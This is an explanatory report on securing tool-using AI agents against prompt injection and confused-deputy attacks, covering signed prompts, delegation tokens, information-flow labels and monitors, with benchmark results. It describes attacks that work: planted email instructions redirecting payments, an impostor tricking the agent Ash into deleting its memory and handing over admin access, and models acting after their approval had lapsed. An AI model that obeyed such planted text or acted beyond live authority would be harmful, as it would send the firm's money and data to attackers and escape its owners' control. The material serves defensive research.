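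In the same example, a tool returns 1,337 emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward something to an attacker. The tags around that email are correct, because the mail tool did return it. Whether the assistant obeys the email depends on a separate rule in the prompt against following instructions from tools. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may follow such rules only partly, and they give no test results.

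### Prompts that carry their ancestry

In Rajagopalan and Rao's design, software at each tool checks the assistant's request and refuses it if the check fails, so enforcement does not rely on the model to respect a mark. An *authenticated prompt* contains its text, an identifier, a link to its parent prompt, a policy and metadata, and the signature covers all of them.

When an agent breaks a task into steps, each step becomes a new prompt. Each new prompt includes the text and signature of its parent and of the *root*, the user's original request. It leaves out the prompts in between, so its record of the chain stays about the same size however long the chain becomes. The checker can follow the parent links back to the root.

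Each policy has a list of what it allows, a list of what it denies, and limits such as the number of messages per hour. Rajagopalan and Rao compute a new prompt's policy from three others:

child's policy = parent's policy ∩ tool's policy ∩ organisation's policy

The symbol ∩ means that the child may do something only if all three policies allow it. The child is denied anything that any of the three denies, and the tightest limit applies. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to deal with an email from the auditor, and the assistant's first step is to call the mail tool. With invented policies, the result is:

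| Policy | Allowed | Denied | Messages per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent (the bookkeeper's request) | Read invoices, read mail, draft mail, send mail | Read payroll | 100 |
| Mail tool | Read mail, draft mail, send mail | Nothing | 50 |
| Firm | Read invoices, read payroll, read mail, draft mail | Delete mail | 200 |
| Child (the mail step) | Read mail, draft mail | Read payroll, delete mail | 50 |

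If text planted in the email gets the assistant to produce a further prompt, such as "send the invoices to this address", the mail step is that prompt's parent. The mail step's allowed list doesn't include sending, and later intersections can't add it back, so the checker rejects the request however persuasive the email was.

Rajagopalan and Rao state four theorems about such chains. Permissions never grow from parent to child, a denial at one step applies to every later step, chains have a maximum length, and no descendant can gain access to anything the root denies. The proofs are short. An intersection can't contain anything missing from one of its sets, and a union contains everything in each of its sets. The length limit holds because the checker counts steps and rejects any prompt over the maximum.

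The rule also blocks legitimate work. "Read invoices" is missing from the bottom row because the mail tool has nothing to do with invoices. If the auditor's email lists the invoices she needs, a step that descends from the mail step can't open them. The host could instead make opening the invoices a second child of the bookkeeper's request. That step would have the right permissions, but its ancestry would no longer show that the email had influenced it.

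The theorems assume that every tool call passes through a checker that works correctly, and that attackers can't compromise the registry of agents' keys. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), a companion paper on tool calls, treats bypassing a checker as comparable to compromising an operating system's kernel and excludes it. A missing policy also adds no restrictions, so a firm that forgets to write one for its mail tool gets a more permissive system even though the theorems still hold. Rajagopalan and Rao regard the need to write good policies as the design's biggest limitation.

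The signature also doesn't show that the bookkeeper wanted the step. The agent signs each new prompt with its own key, including any prompt it writes after reading a malicious email. In one of the paper's scenarios, a document tells the agent to search for a file called "credentials.txt". The policy stops this at the first layer because it denies names containing "credential". That rule would not have helped if the document had asked for the March invoices, which the bookkeeper's policy allows. The paper therefore suggests having another model compare each step with the text of the root request and score how far the step has drifted, but it calls that model a measurement tool and not a security boundary.

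They report detecting every attack in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8 per cent overhead, but leave the details of the evaluation to later appendices. The companion paper also reports a perfect result, on 174 test cases. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform both papers use, so the developers were testing their own system. Perfect scores are also easy to get on attacks that a policy already forbids. In a more demanding test, outsiders would choose the attacks and look for harmful actions that the policy allows.

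### Protecting the history

The same design uses the hash chain and sequence numbers described earlier to protect an agent's record of its actions. Each record belongs to one user or agent, and nobody else can update it. The host can also store *attestations*, signed proofs that particular steps took place, and make later steps depend on them. For example, it might refuse to make a payment until the record contains an attestation that a director approved it, so an email claiming the director's approval would not be enough.

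However, the email's text enters the history as the result of a mail tool call. The chain proves that the tool returned this text and that nobody has altered it since. If the assistant later reads "the director has approved this" in its history, the sentence will be as misleading as it was in the inbox, even though the history passes every check. The attestation requirement still prevents the payment, but only if someone has imposed it.

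### Permission that travels between companies

A supplier or bank can't inspect the firm's prompts and may not trust its host. It needs something it can check for itself before acting on a message from the firm's assistant. The main proposals bind together different things:

| Design | What it binds together |
|---|---|
| Delegation token | A person, one or more agents, a stated scope and a time limit |
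| Payment mandate | A buyer's authorisation and the contents of a transaction |
| Signed agent card | An agent's description of itself and the software build that produced it |
| Zero-knowledge authorisation proof | An agent, one request, its context and a policy |

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) builds its delegation token on OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. The user signs the delegation token, which refers to both the user's and the agent's identity tokens. It also states the agent's scope and either when the delegation token expires or where a service can check whether the user has revoked it.

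*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) extends the idea to chains in which one agent passes work to another. Helixar, Dalugoda's employer, developed HDP, which stands for Human Delegation Provenance. A token names the person who gave permission, describes the permission in ordinary language and ties it to one session. Each time an agent passes on the task, the chain gains a *hop*, a record of which agent acted and what it intended to do. Each hop's signature covers the original signature and every earlier hop.

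A recipient first checks the token's version, expiry time and original signature. It then checks the hops' numbering, signatures and total count, and finally whether the session matches. Dalugoda estimates that all seven checks take less than two milliseconds for ten hops, without a network connection. Altering or deleting a hop in the middle invalidates the signatures that follow it, but removing hops from the end leaves the token as it stood earlier, which is still valid. A recipient would need a separate record of the chain's length to detect the removal.

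In the first version of HDP, the issuer's key signs every hop. A hop's signature therefore shows that the issuer recorded the step but doesn't identify the agent that took it. HDP also doesn't enforce the permission it records. If planted text misleads a legitimate agent, the agent may record a genuine hop with a false summary, and the token will still pass verification. The protocol is most useful after an incident, when investigators want to know who authorised what.

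Other tokens carry the permission itself. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) combines an agent's identity, its permissions and a record of completed work in one chain, and lets each holder narrow the permissions before passing the token on. The bookkeeper's assistant could give a subagent a token that only allows it to read invoices, which the subagent couldn't use to send mail.

### Paying and choosing an agent

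Payment systems tie permission to more specific details. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes several recent protocols for agents that buy things. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's authorisation in signed *mandates*, each tied by a hash to the contents of a transaction. If the bookkeeper authorises a printer at 400 dollars and someone changes the price to 4,000, the hash no longer matches. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol instead lets a merchant identify the agent it is dealing with.

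A valid mandate can still cause trouble if an agent uses it twice, especially when two requests arrive together. Lan and colleagues therefore added a rule to Google's protocol that each mandate works only once. Simultaneous requests can also exceed a spending limit. Suppose the firm allows its assistant to spend 10,000 dollars a day, and two orders for 6,000 arrive at the same moment. Separate checks would approve both, since each is within the limit. *Provable Authority* proposes a protocol that reserves the money as part of the check, leaving only 4,000 dollars for the second order.

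An assistant also has to decide which other agents and tools to use, usually from their own descriptions. An agent's description of itself for other agents is called an *agent card*. An attacker who replaces a card can redirect requests or insert false descriptions of tools. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes two separate checks. When developers build the agent, their build system signs the card together with a record of the exact source code used. When the agent runs, the host checks that the card matches the program presenting it.

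The software build system needs no permanent private key. It proves its identity to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate valid for a few minutes. The build system then signs the card with a temporary key, records the signing in a permanent log and discards the key so that no one can steal it later.

Red Hat's software accepts cards with no build signature, even when it is set to block cards whose signatures fail. This lets teams adopt signing gradually, but an attacker who can replace a card can also leave off the signature. Neither check shows that an agent has the skills its card lists.

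### Taking permission back

A signature remains valid even if the signer changes their mind. Lampson and colleagues addressed this by making delegations expire after a short time, for example 30 minutes, so that the delegate had to ask for a renewal. If the bookkeeper withdraws permission just after a renewal, the assistant can still act for almost 30 minutes. HDP tokens last 24 hours by default, although Dalugoda recommends a lifetime of minutes where security matters more.

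Checking a central register before every action would make withdrawing a permission immediate, but all work would stop whenever the register was unavailable. Lampson and colleagues suggested requiring two sources to agree. One is very secure and issues long-lasting statements, and the other is almost always available and confirms those statements for short periods. An attacker who takes over the second source can delay a withdrawal but can't create a permission.

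Chains of agents add a harder problem, which *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with an agent that exports data. In one case, the organisation gives permission to a managing agent, which passes it on to the exporter. In the other, the organisation also gives the exporter permission directly. Each agent can do the same things in both cases, but if the organisation withdraws the manager's permission, the exporter must stop in the first case and may continue in the second.

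A list of who may do what today therefore isn't enough, and the host also has to record who gave permission to whom. For *N* agents under one owner, Choi and colleagues prove that at least 2 to the power *N*(*N* − 1)/2 different sets of grants can produce the same list today but require different decisions later. With ten agents, that is at least 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion.

They also gave four open-weight models 16 pairs of cases that required opposite decisions, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both cases right. The models got 0 to 2 pairs right with a short extract from the record of events, and 15 or 16 when the researchers added a trusted "allow" or "deny" for the current request. A short extract can leave out the grant that decides the case, so the low scores don't necessarily reflect poor reasoning. But they suggest that a host should work out the answer from its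 full record instead of asking a model to decide from an extract.

### Proving permission without revealing it

A firm may want to show an outside gateway that its assistant's order is within its spending limit without disclosing the limit. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without seeing the private information behind it. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) applies such proofs to individual requests.

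In this model, the gateway receives an identifier for the agent, values computed from the request and its context, a policy identifier, a nonce and a time. The agent's secret, its spending limit and the full request stay private. The proof shows that the private information matches the public values and satisfies the policy. Changing any public value should make the proof fail, so a proof for an order of laptops can't authorise a bank transfer. The gateway also records accepted nonces and rejects any that are reused.

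The prototype binds the agent to a plan, a nonce and a time, but its public statement omits the context and the policy identifier. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández present their security properties as candidates and leave full proofs to future work.

Even a perfect proof may not keep the limit secret, because the gateway's decisions can reveal it. Someone able to submit orders could try larger and larger amounts until one failed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of agents, describes a related case in which a secret setting determines whether an assistant may use an internal tool. An attacker's email gets the model to call the tool, and the attacker learns the setting if they can see an error message or a log showing a refusal.

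The gateway checks the request described in the proof, but the host could then carry out a different one. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández say that ruling this out requires evidence from the running system, such as a report from special hardware showing which program is running, or verifiable receipts for completed actions.

### A valid signature on a bad payment

A language model is badly suited to checking signatures. HDP uses Ed25519 signatures, and verifying one takes thousands of exact multiplications of numbers about 77 digits long. A single wrong digit can change the answer. The host therefore has to check the signature and report the result.

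*System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* (Tretyakov, 2026) describes software that checks each signature against a list of trusted public keys and applies the firm's rules before the text enters the model's input. If the host accepts both signed and unsigned text, however, only a label distinguishes them, and the model may ignore it.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* makes this point precisely about Spotlighting, the method described earlier for marking outside text. Suppose a model leaks data after reading an unmarked email. For any marking that preserves the differences between texts, there is another possible model that reacts the same way to the marked email, so marking alone doesn't guarantee security. A model that never follows instructions in marked text would be secure, but a formal proof can't show that a particular product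 uses such a model. That takes experiments, and the ones described so far found large differences between models.

Signing is also far from universal. Dalugoda cites a survey of 30 deployed agents in which only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Ordinary text is even harder to verify, because few web pages or emails carry a signature from the person who wrote them. A website's security certificate identifies the site, and many mail providers sign messages on behalf of a domain, but neither identifies the author of a comment or the person using an account. The bookkeeper's firm can't refuse all unsigned mail, because its customers and auditor send it.

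Suppose the bookkeeper signs an instruction to pay the printing company's March invoice, up to 5,000 dollars. A valid signature on a new request doesn't show whether someone has already paid the invoice by cheque, whether the bookkeeper may still approve payments of this size, or whether the printing company did the work. The firm could check the first two against its records, but someone would have to judge the third.

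Now suppose an unsigned email says that the printing company has changed banks. In response, the assistant prepares a payment to the new account, which belongs to a thief. The assistant signs the payment request, which derives from the bookkeeper's genuine instruction and stays within its limit. The money goes to the thief even though every signature is valid and the history is an intact record of what the mail tool returned.

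The bookkeeper could prevent this by including the account number in the signed instruction, as a payment mandate might. That works well for regular suppliers, but for a new one the bookkeeper would first have to find and check the number, which is part of the work the firm wanted the assistant to do. Signing more details leaves an outsider less to change, but it also delegates less to the assistant. If the bookkeeper leaves the account number to the assistant, the host can catch the fraud only if it has a record that the number came from a stranger's email.

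## System designs: tracking sources and enforcing permission outside the model

The thief got paid because the assistant had permission to pay the printing company and used it when a stranger told it to. Programs made this kind of mistake long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated source code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

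Checking the compiler's identity would not have helped, because the operating system had already identified the compiler, which did have permission to open the file. The system had no information showing that the compiler was opening this file for the user rather than the company. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that names a file and carries the permission to use it. A user who can't write to the billing file has no such reference to give the compiler, so the user can't get the compiler to use its own permission instead.

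An email assistant is harder to protect, because a stranger can influence it through any sentence it reads. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping one record of who gave permission to whom and another of where each piece of content came from and where it went. The firm's mailbox belongs in both, because the assistant needs permission to read it and strangers can send messages to it. A check that uses only the permission record will approve the thief's payment.

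### Labels that travel with the data

In *information-flow control*, the host attaches a *provenance label* to each piece of data to record where it came from, and carries the label along as programs copy, combine and summarise the data. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, formally defined what it means for a program to be free from confused-deputy attacks and related that definition to the integrity that such labels protect.

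Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the method to agents. Each label has two parts, the people who could have written the data and the people who may read it. When the assistant combines *x* and *y*, the host works out the new label like this:

writers(*x* with *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

readers(*x* with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

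Suppose the bookkeeper, the director and the auditor may read the March invoices, but only the bookkeeper and the director may read the payroll. Only the bookkeeper and the director may then read a note that draws on both. If the note also draws on a stranger's email, its list of possible writers includes the stranger. Many systems reduce the list of writers to a single label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and treat any mixture containing untrusted data as untrusted. The "untrusted" label means only that someone outside the firm could have shaped the data, which may still be true.

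Before each tool call, the host compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- A call with real consequences may go ahead only if the call and its details are trusted.
- Information may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

The rule about recipients doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits what an injected instruction can leak.

Labels spread quickly because nobody can be certain which parts of its input a language model used. The host therefore has to give each output the combined label of everything the model read. Once the assistant has opened one stranger's email, all its later output is untrusted, and it can't send or delete anything or make payments. Costa and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, some with planted attacks. An ordinary agent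 completed 93.3 per cent of the Slack tasks without the checks and 20.0 per cent with them.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that makes decisions. It divides the assistant's work among three components:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and pulls out whatever the program needs.
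3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, keeps a label on every value and checks the policy before each tool call.

The division between the two models follows a pattern Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In Leong's summary, CaMeL separates control flow from data flow, so untrusted data can't change the program the agent runs.

Suppose the bookkeeper writes, "Send the auditor the March invoices, with a summary of what she asked for." The planning model writes a program that fetches the auditor's latest email, has the tool-less model summarise it, and sends the summary and invoices to a recipient. Costa and colleagues sensibly suggest that the decision to send a message and the recipient must be trusted, but the text may be untrusted. The table also includes their rule about readers.

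| Where the recipient's address came from | Label on the address | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's entry in the firm's contact list | Trusted | Sent, although the summary is untrusted |
| The body of the email, extracted by the tool-less model | Untrusted | Stopped |
| A supplier's entry in the contact list | Trusted | Stopped, because the supplier may not read the invoices |

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the payroll, the planning model never sees it, so no call to forward the payroll reaches the check. The call using the address from the email fails even if the auditor really has a new address. The host can't distinguish that case from a theft, so someone has to confirm the address another way. The same rule would have stopped the printing company's payment, because the new account number came from an email.

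The email can still spoil the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of a message that tells the isolated model to return an empty summary. Their policy lets this through because it allows untrusted text in the body. A firm could require the body to be trusted as well, but then the assistant couldn't summarise mail from outside the firm.

### Letting the planner learn one bit

Some plans depend on what the text contains. The request "If anyone has asked for a meeting, put it in my calendar" has no fixed sequence of steps, so a planning model without access to the emails can't carry it out.

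FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, handles such requests by releasing information in small amounts. When a tool returns a result, FIDES hides it behind a variable name only if showing it would make the conversation less trusted. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. To get information about the contents, the planning model queries an isolated model and restricts the answer to yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. It can then have the isolated model extract the meeting's details into another variable and pass that variable to the calendar, again without reading it.

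A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among eight options carries at most three, which is too little to hold an injected instruction. A policy can therefore allow the planning model to act on such an answer even when the email behind it is untrusted. An attacker still controls the answer. A false "yes" to "does this email request a meeting?" produces a bogus calendar entry that the bookkeeper can delete, but a false "yes" to "is this invoice genuine?" could cost the firm the whole amount. Whoever writes the policy therefore has to consider what depends on the answer as well as how many bits it carries.

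### What the checks cost

In AgentDojo's attack tests, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent. FIDES let 21 through with its policy checks off and none with them on. These counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly. The next table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed without attacks.

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
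| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES's completion rate is 8 percentage points higher than an ordinary agent's under the same checks. A firm that now runs its assistant with no checks would care more that completion, averaged over the four environments, falls from 84 per cent without protection to 50 per cent with FIDES.

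Part of that loss occurs because the model handles variables poorly, and a stronger model should recover that part. With o1, a reasoning model from 2024, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under checks grew to 16 points. With the checks off, FIDES was only 6.3 points behind the ordinary agent. Current models are much more capable than o1, so the remaining loss may well be smaller now, but it won't disappear because the policy forbids some of the tasks.

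The result of zero successful attacks also needs careful interpretation. AgentDojo supplies no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. That gives a clean test of the enforcement, but a firm labelling its own data won't know in advance where attacks will appear.

### Did the email cause the call?

CaMeL and FIDES restrict what the planning model can read. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, let the agent read everything and test each tool call before the host carries it out. If the bookkeeper's request is the reason for a call, the agent should still propose it when the outside text has lost its power to persuade. They define the influence of outside text on a call as:

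control effect = log P(call, given the full text) − log P(call, given the weakened text)

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to summarize an email that contains an instruction to forward the invoices. If the agent would forward them with probability 0.6 after reading the full email and 0.01 after reading a weakened version, the effect is log(0.6/0.01), or about 4.1. For a call the bookkeeper did request, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.90, for an effect of about 0.05. Providers of commercial models don't usually reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the agent a second time on the weakened text and checks whether it makes the same call.

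A separate model weakens the text in up to three stages. It turns anything that looks like code or a form into plain sentences, rewrites instructions like "you should send the report" as statements like "the text states that the report should be sent", and tones down claims that one thing requires another. The second run keeps the agent's earlier actions fixed, so that a difference in the next call comes from the text and not from small changes that built up in earlier steps. If the call reappears with different details, another model judges whether it still fits the user's task. The agent uses the full text to carry out the task, because the rewriting can lose details that a tool needs.

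He et al. also measured CaMeL and IPIGuard, a design in which the agent plans ahead but can use read-only tools freely. The completion figures are for harmless AgentDojo tasks, the attack success figures are averages over four kinds of attack, and the times are for Gemini under one of those attacks.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash: completed | Gemini: attack success | Llama 3.3 70B: completed | Llama: attack success | Seconds per task |
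|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 16.9% | 59.8% | 15.5% | 11 |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 0% | 37.0% | 0% | 165 |
| IPIGuard | 73.9% | 3.4% | 57.6% | 2.2% | 103 |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0% | 54.4% | 0% | 32 |

IPIGuard and AttriGuard both beat the undefended Gemini agent on harmless tasks, which a security check alone can't explain. He et al. found that Gemini often stopped to ask the user for the current time and that IPIGuard's fixed plan prevented this. AttriGuard adds an instruction about grouping tool calls, which may have helped similarly. Differences of about ten points between designs could therefore come from implementation details like these. CaMeL's loss of about 20 points on both models is harder to dismiss, although the people who measured it were promoting a competing design.

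AttriGuard offers no guarantee. In tests by He and colleagues, attackers who knew how it worked had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. They succeeded in 6.6 per cent of cases on Gemini and 9.8 per cent on Llama. On Gemini, MELON had stopped every fixed attack in the same sample, but this adaptive method succeeded against it in 82 per cent of cases. AttriGuard is also probably weaker against false facts than against instructions. Its rewriting is meant to preserve facts, so a false statement such as "our bank account has changed" would remain, and AttriGuard might then allow the payment.

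### Comparing two actions

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, when the invoice contains a line asking for payment to account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, because the user asked for the invoice to be paid, but it must take the recipient from the user. In general, the user or the deploying company must authorize the operation and its target, while outside content may fill in other details.

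PROVISO trains a small network instead of enforcing this rule directly. The network estimates how well each of two actions will turn out, the one the agent proposes and an alternative, which may be a refusal or another way of doing the task. Each passage is tagged with its role, so the same sentence is a different input when it comes from a tool than when it comes from the user. The host then carries out the action with the higher estimate. Including an alternative means the decision accounts for what a refusal would leave undone. For example, blocking the payment to C leaves the invoice unpaid, whereas paying B defeats the attack and finishes the job.

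With Gemma 4 31B on AgentDojo, PROVISO completed 87.6 per cent of harmless tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.28 per cent of the time. SecAlign, the training method described earlier, completed 88.7 per cent, with an attack success rate of 3.46 per cent. PROVISO's combined figures are the best of any design here, but the test conditions were easier than those a firm would face. Yan and colleagues fitted the network separately to each benchmark, using outcomes from that benchmark, and didn't test attacks designed to beat it. On AgentDojo, PROVISO also tried both courses of action in a copy of the environment before choosing. A firm can test a spreadsheet edit this way, but its bank is unlikely to let it test a transfer.

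The AgentDojo score is also weak evidence that the source tags matter, because in that test outside text entered the network as part of the record of each trial run, without a tag of its own.

### Permission that lapses before the act

An assistant may act on an approval that no longer holds, for example by sending a payment after the bookkeeper has changed her mind. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 security advisories for three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, in which an approval didn't cover what the software did. In five, something changed after the approval. In one of these, a user approved running a script, and the product ran it after someone had rewritten its contents. In the other twelve, the product did something the approval had never included, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen hadn't shown.

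Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check authority in the same indivisible step that makes the change permanent. The check must find a single live approval for this exact action, given on facts that are still true. Checking these conditions separately isn't enough, because different approvals could satisfy them. Suppose the bookkeeper approves an invoice and the printing company then sends a corrected version with a higher total. The director approves the new version but later withdraws that approval. The bookkeeper's approval is still live but covers the old version, while the director's covers the current version but is no longer live. Software that separately checks whether any approval is live and whether any approval is for the current version would pass both checks and pay a total that no live approval covers.

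Models are bad at noticing such changes on their own. Santos-Grueiro told five models to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held, then altered the approval or one of the conditions partway through the task. Each model did 36 runs under each of three experimental conditions. The table shows, for two of the models, how many of each 36 runs ended in an unauthorised change.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
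|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Both models obeyed the rule when someone told them about the change. When they had only a status tool, GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 runs and Sonnet in 12, which accounts for most of the difference. Task scores can hide the problem. In another test on three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, four models made changes after they no longer had permission, and the official scorer gave them all full marks because it checked only the final database.

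The protected version made no unauthorised changes, but that result was almost guaranteed because the enforcement and the scoring used the same rule. The more useful finding is that the protection added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50. It works best when one service holds both the approval and the thing being changed. If the firm's approvals are in one system and its payments in another, the approval system has to issue a short-lived, single-use reservation. The payment can then still go through if the bookkeeper withdraws approval before the reservation expires.

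### What a working gate lets through

A *reference monitor* is a check outside the model that every action must pass before the host carries it out. Leong built one for the file assistant described earlier and tested it with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The monitor checks a keyed hash on each memory record before the model can see the record. For deletions, the host also needs a token that covers a particular folder. The host issues this token in advance and never shows it to the model. Leong ran the test on a real directory of files and compared its contents before and after each trial.

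In 750 of the 1,350 trials, the record was forged, altered, out of date, replayed or unsigned, and the monitor rejected all 750. Across the whole test, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside a token's scope, but no file outside it was deleted. In 34 of those attempts, the path appeared to be inside the permitted folder but led out of it through a link. A check that read only the path's text would have allowed all 34.

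Leong calls this a test of correctness. A record signed with the wrong key always fails the comparison, and the 750 trials ended before any model ran, so repeating them doesn't measure how often a clever attacker would succeed. The result shows that the code does what its design requires. Such tests are useful because programmers make mistakes. Another round found that a record dated ten minutes in the future passed the freshness check. But the test didn't cover a stolen token, a leaked key, or a race between two requests. Gemini also called a code-execution tool that was missing from the monitor's list, and although the sandbox ran nothing, a real host might have run the code.

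In other trials, the assistant received a validly signed tool record asking for a deletion inside the permitted folder, and the host held a valid token for that folder. Nobody in charge had asked for the deletion. The assistant deleted files in 31 of 42 trials. Every check passed, and the monitor followed its policy. Like Hardy's compiler, the system used a real permission for someone who had no right to it.

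Making the assistant more capable also slightly increased unwanted deletions. Claude had often reached the limit on reply length. When Leong raised that limit, wanted deletions across the three models rose from 120 to 144 out of 150, and unwanted deletions rose from 31 to 36 out of 42.

Provenance labels could stop these deletions if the host treated the record as untrusted because its contents came from a tool. They wouldn't help if the host trusted the contents because of a valid signature, which is why Leong thinks label-based designs share the problem. Whoever sets up the labels has to decide whether material from that tool may determine what gets deleted.

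### Instructions that belong in a document

Strict labelling also blocks work that people want done. In several of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so FIDES refuses the payment. Costa et al. count these failures as intended. He et al. excluded such cases, removing 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases. They argue that if a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, an attacker who can edit the file can just add an item, without needing prompt injection.

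That argument is sound, but it leaves the bookkeeper with a list the assistant won't work through. If labels show that only the firm's staff can edit the file containing the list, the host can treat it as trusted, and the assistant can follow it. For an auditor's email, FIDES could let the assistant select from a menu that the firm had approved, such as "schedule a meeting" or "forward to the bookkeeper", but not add an item to the menu. Costa and colleagues also mention upgrading a document to trusted after a detector finds no injection in it, but they warn against relying on this too heavily, since any attack the detector misses would carry a trusted label.

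Someone also has to write the policies. Santos-Grueiro proves that an incomplete policy can permit a forbidden action even when enforcement is perfect. A policy that is too broad can be as useless. In a separate test of filtering by source, Leong cut attack success from 18.5 per cent to zero, but the same settings blocked every harmless privileged request that came from a user or a tool. Costa and colleagues suggest taking some labels from existing records, such as treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. PROVISO learns from outcomes instead of using hand-written rules, but someone has to label those outcomes.

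Systems usually respond to a blocked call by asking the user for approval, but people who see too many requests stop reading them. Costa and colleagues give this as a reason to use fixed checks instead of constant confirmation. In their banking results, adding the checks lowered the share of tasks completed by 61 percentage points for the ordinary agent and 12.5 for FIDES. If the host asked for approval each time instead of refusing, the bookkeeper might face a question in roughly six tasks out of ten with the ordinary agent and one in eight with FIDES.

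Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, reduce the questions in another way. The agent must state what a tool call will do and why. After the ordinary permission checks, the server compares that statement with its own records. It refuses the call if the two contradict each other, sends uncertain cases to a person, and lets the call go ahead if they match, although a risky call may still need confirmation. The statement can never add to the agent's permissions. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that an attacker could still flood the queue of uncertain cases.

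The value of an approval depends on what the person sees when giving it. A busy bookkeeper will probably approve "Pay the printing company $4,200?" because it looks routine. A host that keeps provenance labels can add that the account number came from an email that arrived this morning and doesn't match the number on file.

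## Live trials and incidents: what happens in running systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided in advance which instructions were genuine and then recorded what the models did. Nobody does this for an assistant in daily use, so the evidence about running systems is patchier. It comes mainly from people trying to break working agents, companies' explanations of what went wrong, and searches for planted instructions on the public web.

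### The second Chris

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week trial in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six working agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging apps, stored memory and tools. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. It could run commands on its machine and rewrite its own instruction files. OpenClaw's security guidance advises against letting untrusted people message an agent directly, but the trial required it.

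One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher, with no authority over Ash, repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord gives each account an ID that stays the same when the display name changes. Ash noticed that the ID did not match the name and refused again.

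The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash, still using the name "Chris". Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and judged who was speaking mainly by the display name and tone. It complied with a request to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and let the researcher rename it and reassign administrative access.

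The impostor's account had the same ID in both channels, so the ID could still expose the impostor, but Ash needed a record of the real Chris's ID to compare it with. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's standing instructions, which would help on Discord but not when the owner writes by email or text message. A comparison made by the host would be safer, because Ash could rewrite its own instructions.

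The trick worked again after the two weeks were over. A researcher posing as Chris falsely told Ash that a named person was trying to harm Chris, and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its whole mailing list and other people, and anyone who checked the message would have found that it really did come from Ash.

### When the agents refused

Other attacks failed. One researcher tried to get an agent to post a fake system update containing encoded instructions for other agents. When that didn't work, the researcher put the commands in an image, then in made-up configuration settings and tags. The agent refused more than 14 variations, replying at one point that "fake authority tags don't grant authority".

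The requests were plainly harmful as well as falsely tagged, so the agent's response may not have been a source check. The fake update told other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false story about a data wipe. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agent responded to what the requests meant, not to their format or claimed authority. The case therefore gives little evidence of how the agent would have treated a harmless-looking request with the same false tags.

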